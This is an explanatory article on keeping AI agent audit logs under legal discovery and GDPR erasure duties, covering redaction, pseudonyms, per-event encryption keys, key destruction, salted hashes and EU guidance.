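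News Plaintiffs (2026), the news organisations' request for sanctions against OpenAI, describes how the company used an AI tool to de-identify the chats, making over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. OpenAI called this "intentionally robust", but the judge called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions that January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, under a new privacy protocol.

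The request for sanctions also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order and had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because they no longer existed. OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the sample.

A court can suspend a company's schedule for deleting its audit trail, and can make the company show an opponent whatever it has kept. Neither the company nor its customers can prevent this once the data exists, so the earliest protection is to leave some data out of the trail.

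### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction at capture removes data before the software writes the log. It suits credentials particularly well because investigators don't need the actual password or key. The log can record an access key's identifier, owner and permissions instead.

Redacting other content at capture is riskier. OpenAI could redact its chats again because it still had the originals, but a company that redacts too much at capture loses that text permanently. Automatic tools also miss names that appear in unusual forms. A company could first run its redaction tool on a few hundred old traces and check whether investigators can still answer their usual questions.

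Pseudonyms keep more of the record's value. The software replaces "Ana Silva" with "person 7F3A" in every event and stores the real name in a separate table that few people can open. An investigator can follow person 7F3A through the whole trace without learning who she is. If she asks for erasure, the company deletes her row from the table.

The pseudonym should be random. If the software derived it from a customer's email address with a plain hash, anyone who knew the address could recompute it after the row linking it to her was deleted. A complaint that mentions her daughter's wedding in Porto on June 3 may also identify her without any name. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data for a company that can link it back to people, and deleting the row doesn't always remove that ability.

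### Showing an auditor three events out of 1,000

Encryption lets a company keep the full text and decide later who may read it. Suppose three of the 1,000 events in a log concern Ana Silva: the agent reads her file in event 212, requests her refund in event 640, and receives the bank's reply in event 641. An auditor investigating the refund has no reason to see the other 997 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their Agent Flight Recorder for this situation. The software derives the key for each payload in two steps from a single master secret:

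Kₜ = HKDF(master, batch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

HKDF is a standard function that always produces the same key from the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a key to the inputs. The company gives the auditor the keys for events 212, 640 and 641. The auditor decrypts the three payloads, hashes each one and compares the result with the hash in the tamper-evident log. A match shows that the text is genuine, and the three keys reveal nothing about the other payloads.

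It works only if both sides cooperate. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that someone who obtains a batch key, for instance through a subpoena, can derive every event key in that batch. Ana's events fall in two batches, so the two batch keys would open 200 events, including 197 unrelated to her.

### Erasing data by destroying keys

Encrypted text is unreadable without its key, so destroying the key can have the same effect as deleting the text, including in copies and backups that are hard to reach. But if Ana asks for erasure and no exception applies, deleting the keys for her three events in the Flight Recorder would erase nothing, because the software can derive the same keys again in a fraction of a second.

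Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the company must destroy or replace the batch-level keys. But their formula derives the batch keys from the master secret, so deleting only the batch keys is no better.

| What the company destroys | Can it still read Ana's events? | Other events lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three derived event keys | Yes | None |
| The two batch keys as well | Yes, from the master secret | None |
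| The master secret and every key derived from it | No | 997, unless the company re-encrypts them first |
| Three independent random keys | No | None |

Independent random keys avoid the problem. The software generates a new key for each event and saves it in a table. For 1,000 events, the 32-byte keys take up 32 KB. The software can encrypt the table with a main key, which can unlock a stored key but can't recreate a deleted one. The three keys also have to be gone from every backup of the table. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the erasure is complete only when the last backup containing those keys expires.

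Readable copies may also exist elsewhere. If event 213 is a model call whose prompt includes Ana's file, four events concern her, and a long conversation could produce dozens. The company needs an index of which events contain whose data, and that index is itself personal data. An event can also concern two people. If event 640 held the supervisor's approval and Ana's details in the same payload, destroying its key would delete both, so separate keys for sensitive fields are worth the small extra space.

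If a legal hold covers the refund, the company can't destroy the keys yet. It could move them to a store that only its lawyers can open, much as OpenAI separated its deleted chats, and destroy the keys when the hold ends. During the hold, the staff who run the agent would be unable to read Ana's data.

### What can still be learned after erasure

Once the three keys are gone, the log still shows that the agent called the payments tool at 10:05, because the Flight Recorder leaves tool names and times unencrypted. Someone with access to bank records could match that time to Ana's payment.

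The payload's hash also remains, and it can reveal short content. Anyone who has the hash can guess the text, hash the guess and compare the two, even though the hash itself can't be reversed. A field that contains either "approved" or "refused" takes two guesses at most. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests 100 million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. A long email is safe in practice, unless it follows a template in which only the name and amount change.

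The standard remedy is to add a long random value r, called a salt, before hashing:

h = H(r ‖ payload).

The software stores r inside the encrypted payload, so r becomes unreadable when the payload does. Anyone trying to guess the email from its hash would then have to guess r too, which is hopeless if r has 32 random bytes. But if a copy of the erased email turns up later, investigators can no longer use the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

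### Text that several records share

In a content-addressed store, several events can point to one copy of a text. If Ana's file appears unchanged in five events across three runs, the company can erase it from all of them by deleting one item. But slightly edited versions are stored separately, so someone has to search for those as well.

Deleting data by run can leave some of it behind. If the company deletes one of the three runs, the other two still point to the file, so the store has to keep it. Most such stores count the references to each item and delete it when the count reaches zero. An erasure request has to delete the file even if runs still point to it, unless any one of the runs is under a legal hold.

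Using a separate random key for each event would also cancel the saving from storing identical text once, because the same text encrypted with five keys becomes five different files. A company can avoid this by encrypting the file once with a random content key, then storing five copies of that key, each encrypted with a different event's key. Deleting one event's key ends access through that event only. To erase the file, the company must destroy every copy of the content key. The file's address also needs protection, because it is normally a plain hash of the text, which outsiders can use to test guesses about the content. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret held by the store.

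### Hashes and blockchains under European guidance

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. In a joint 2019 paper, the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor similarly cautioned that a hash can still identify someone if the range of possible inputs is small or other information is attached to the hash.

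In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued draft guidelines on blockchains, whose records are designed to be permanent. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where that conflicts with data protection principles, and said that personal data is still personal data after it is encrypted or hashed. It also said that technical impossibility doesn't justify ignoring people's rights, and that a company might have to delete the whole chain if it wasn't designed to allow erasure. The board preferred designs that keep the data off the chain and publish only a value that becomes meaningless once the data and the secret used to compute that value are deleted.

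The Flight Recorder comes close to this because the value it publishes for each batch contains no event content. To guess Ana's refund from that value, someone would have to reconstruct all 100 records in her batch exactly, plus the previous published value. The hashes in the company's own log are much easier to attack, so they need a salt.

Whether a hash counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. So a customer who stores only the latest hash of a supplier's log probably holds no personal data, while the supplier does if it can still read the log.
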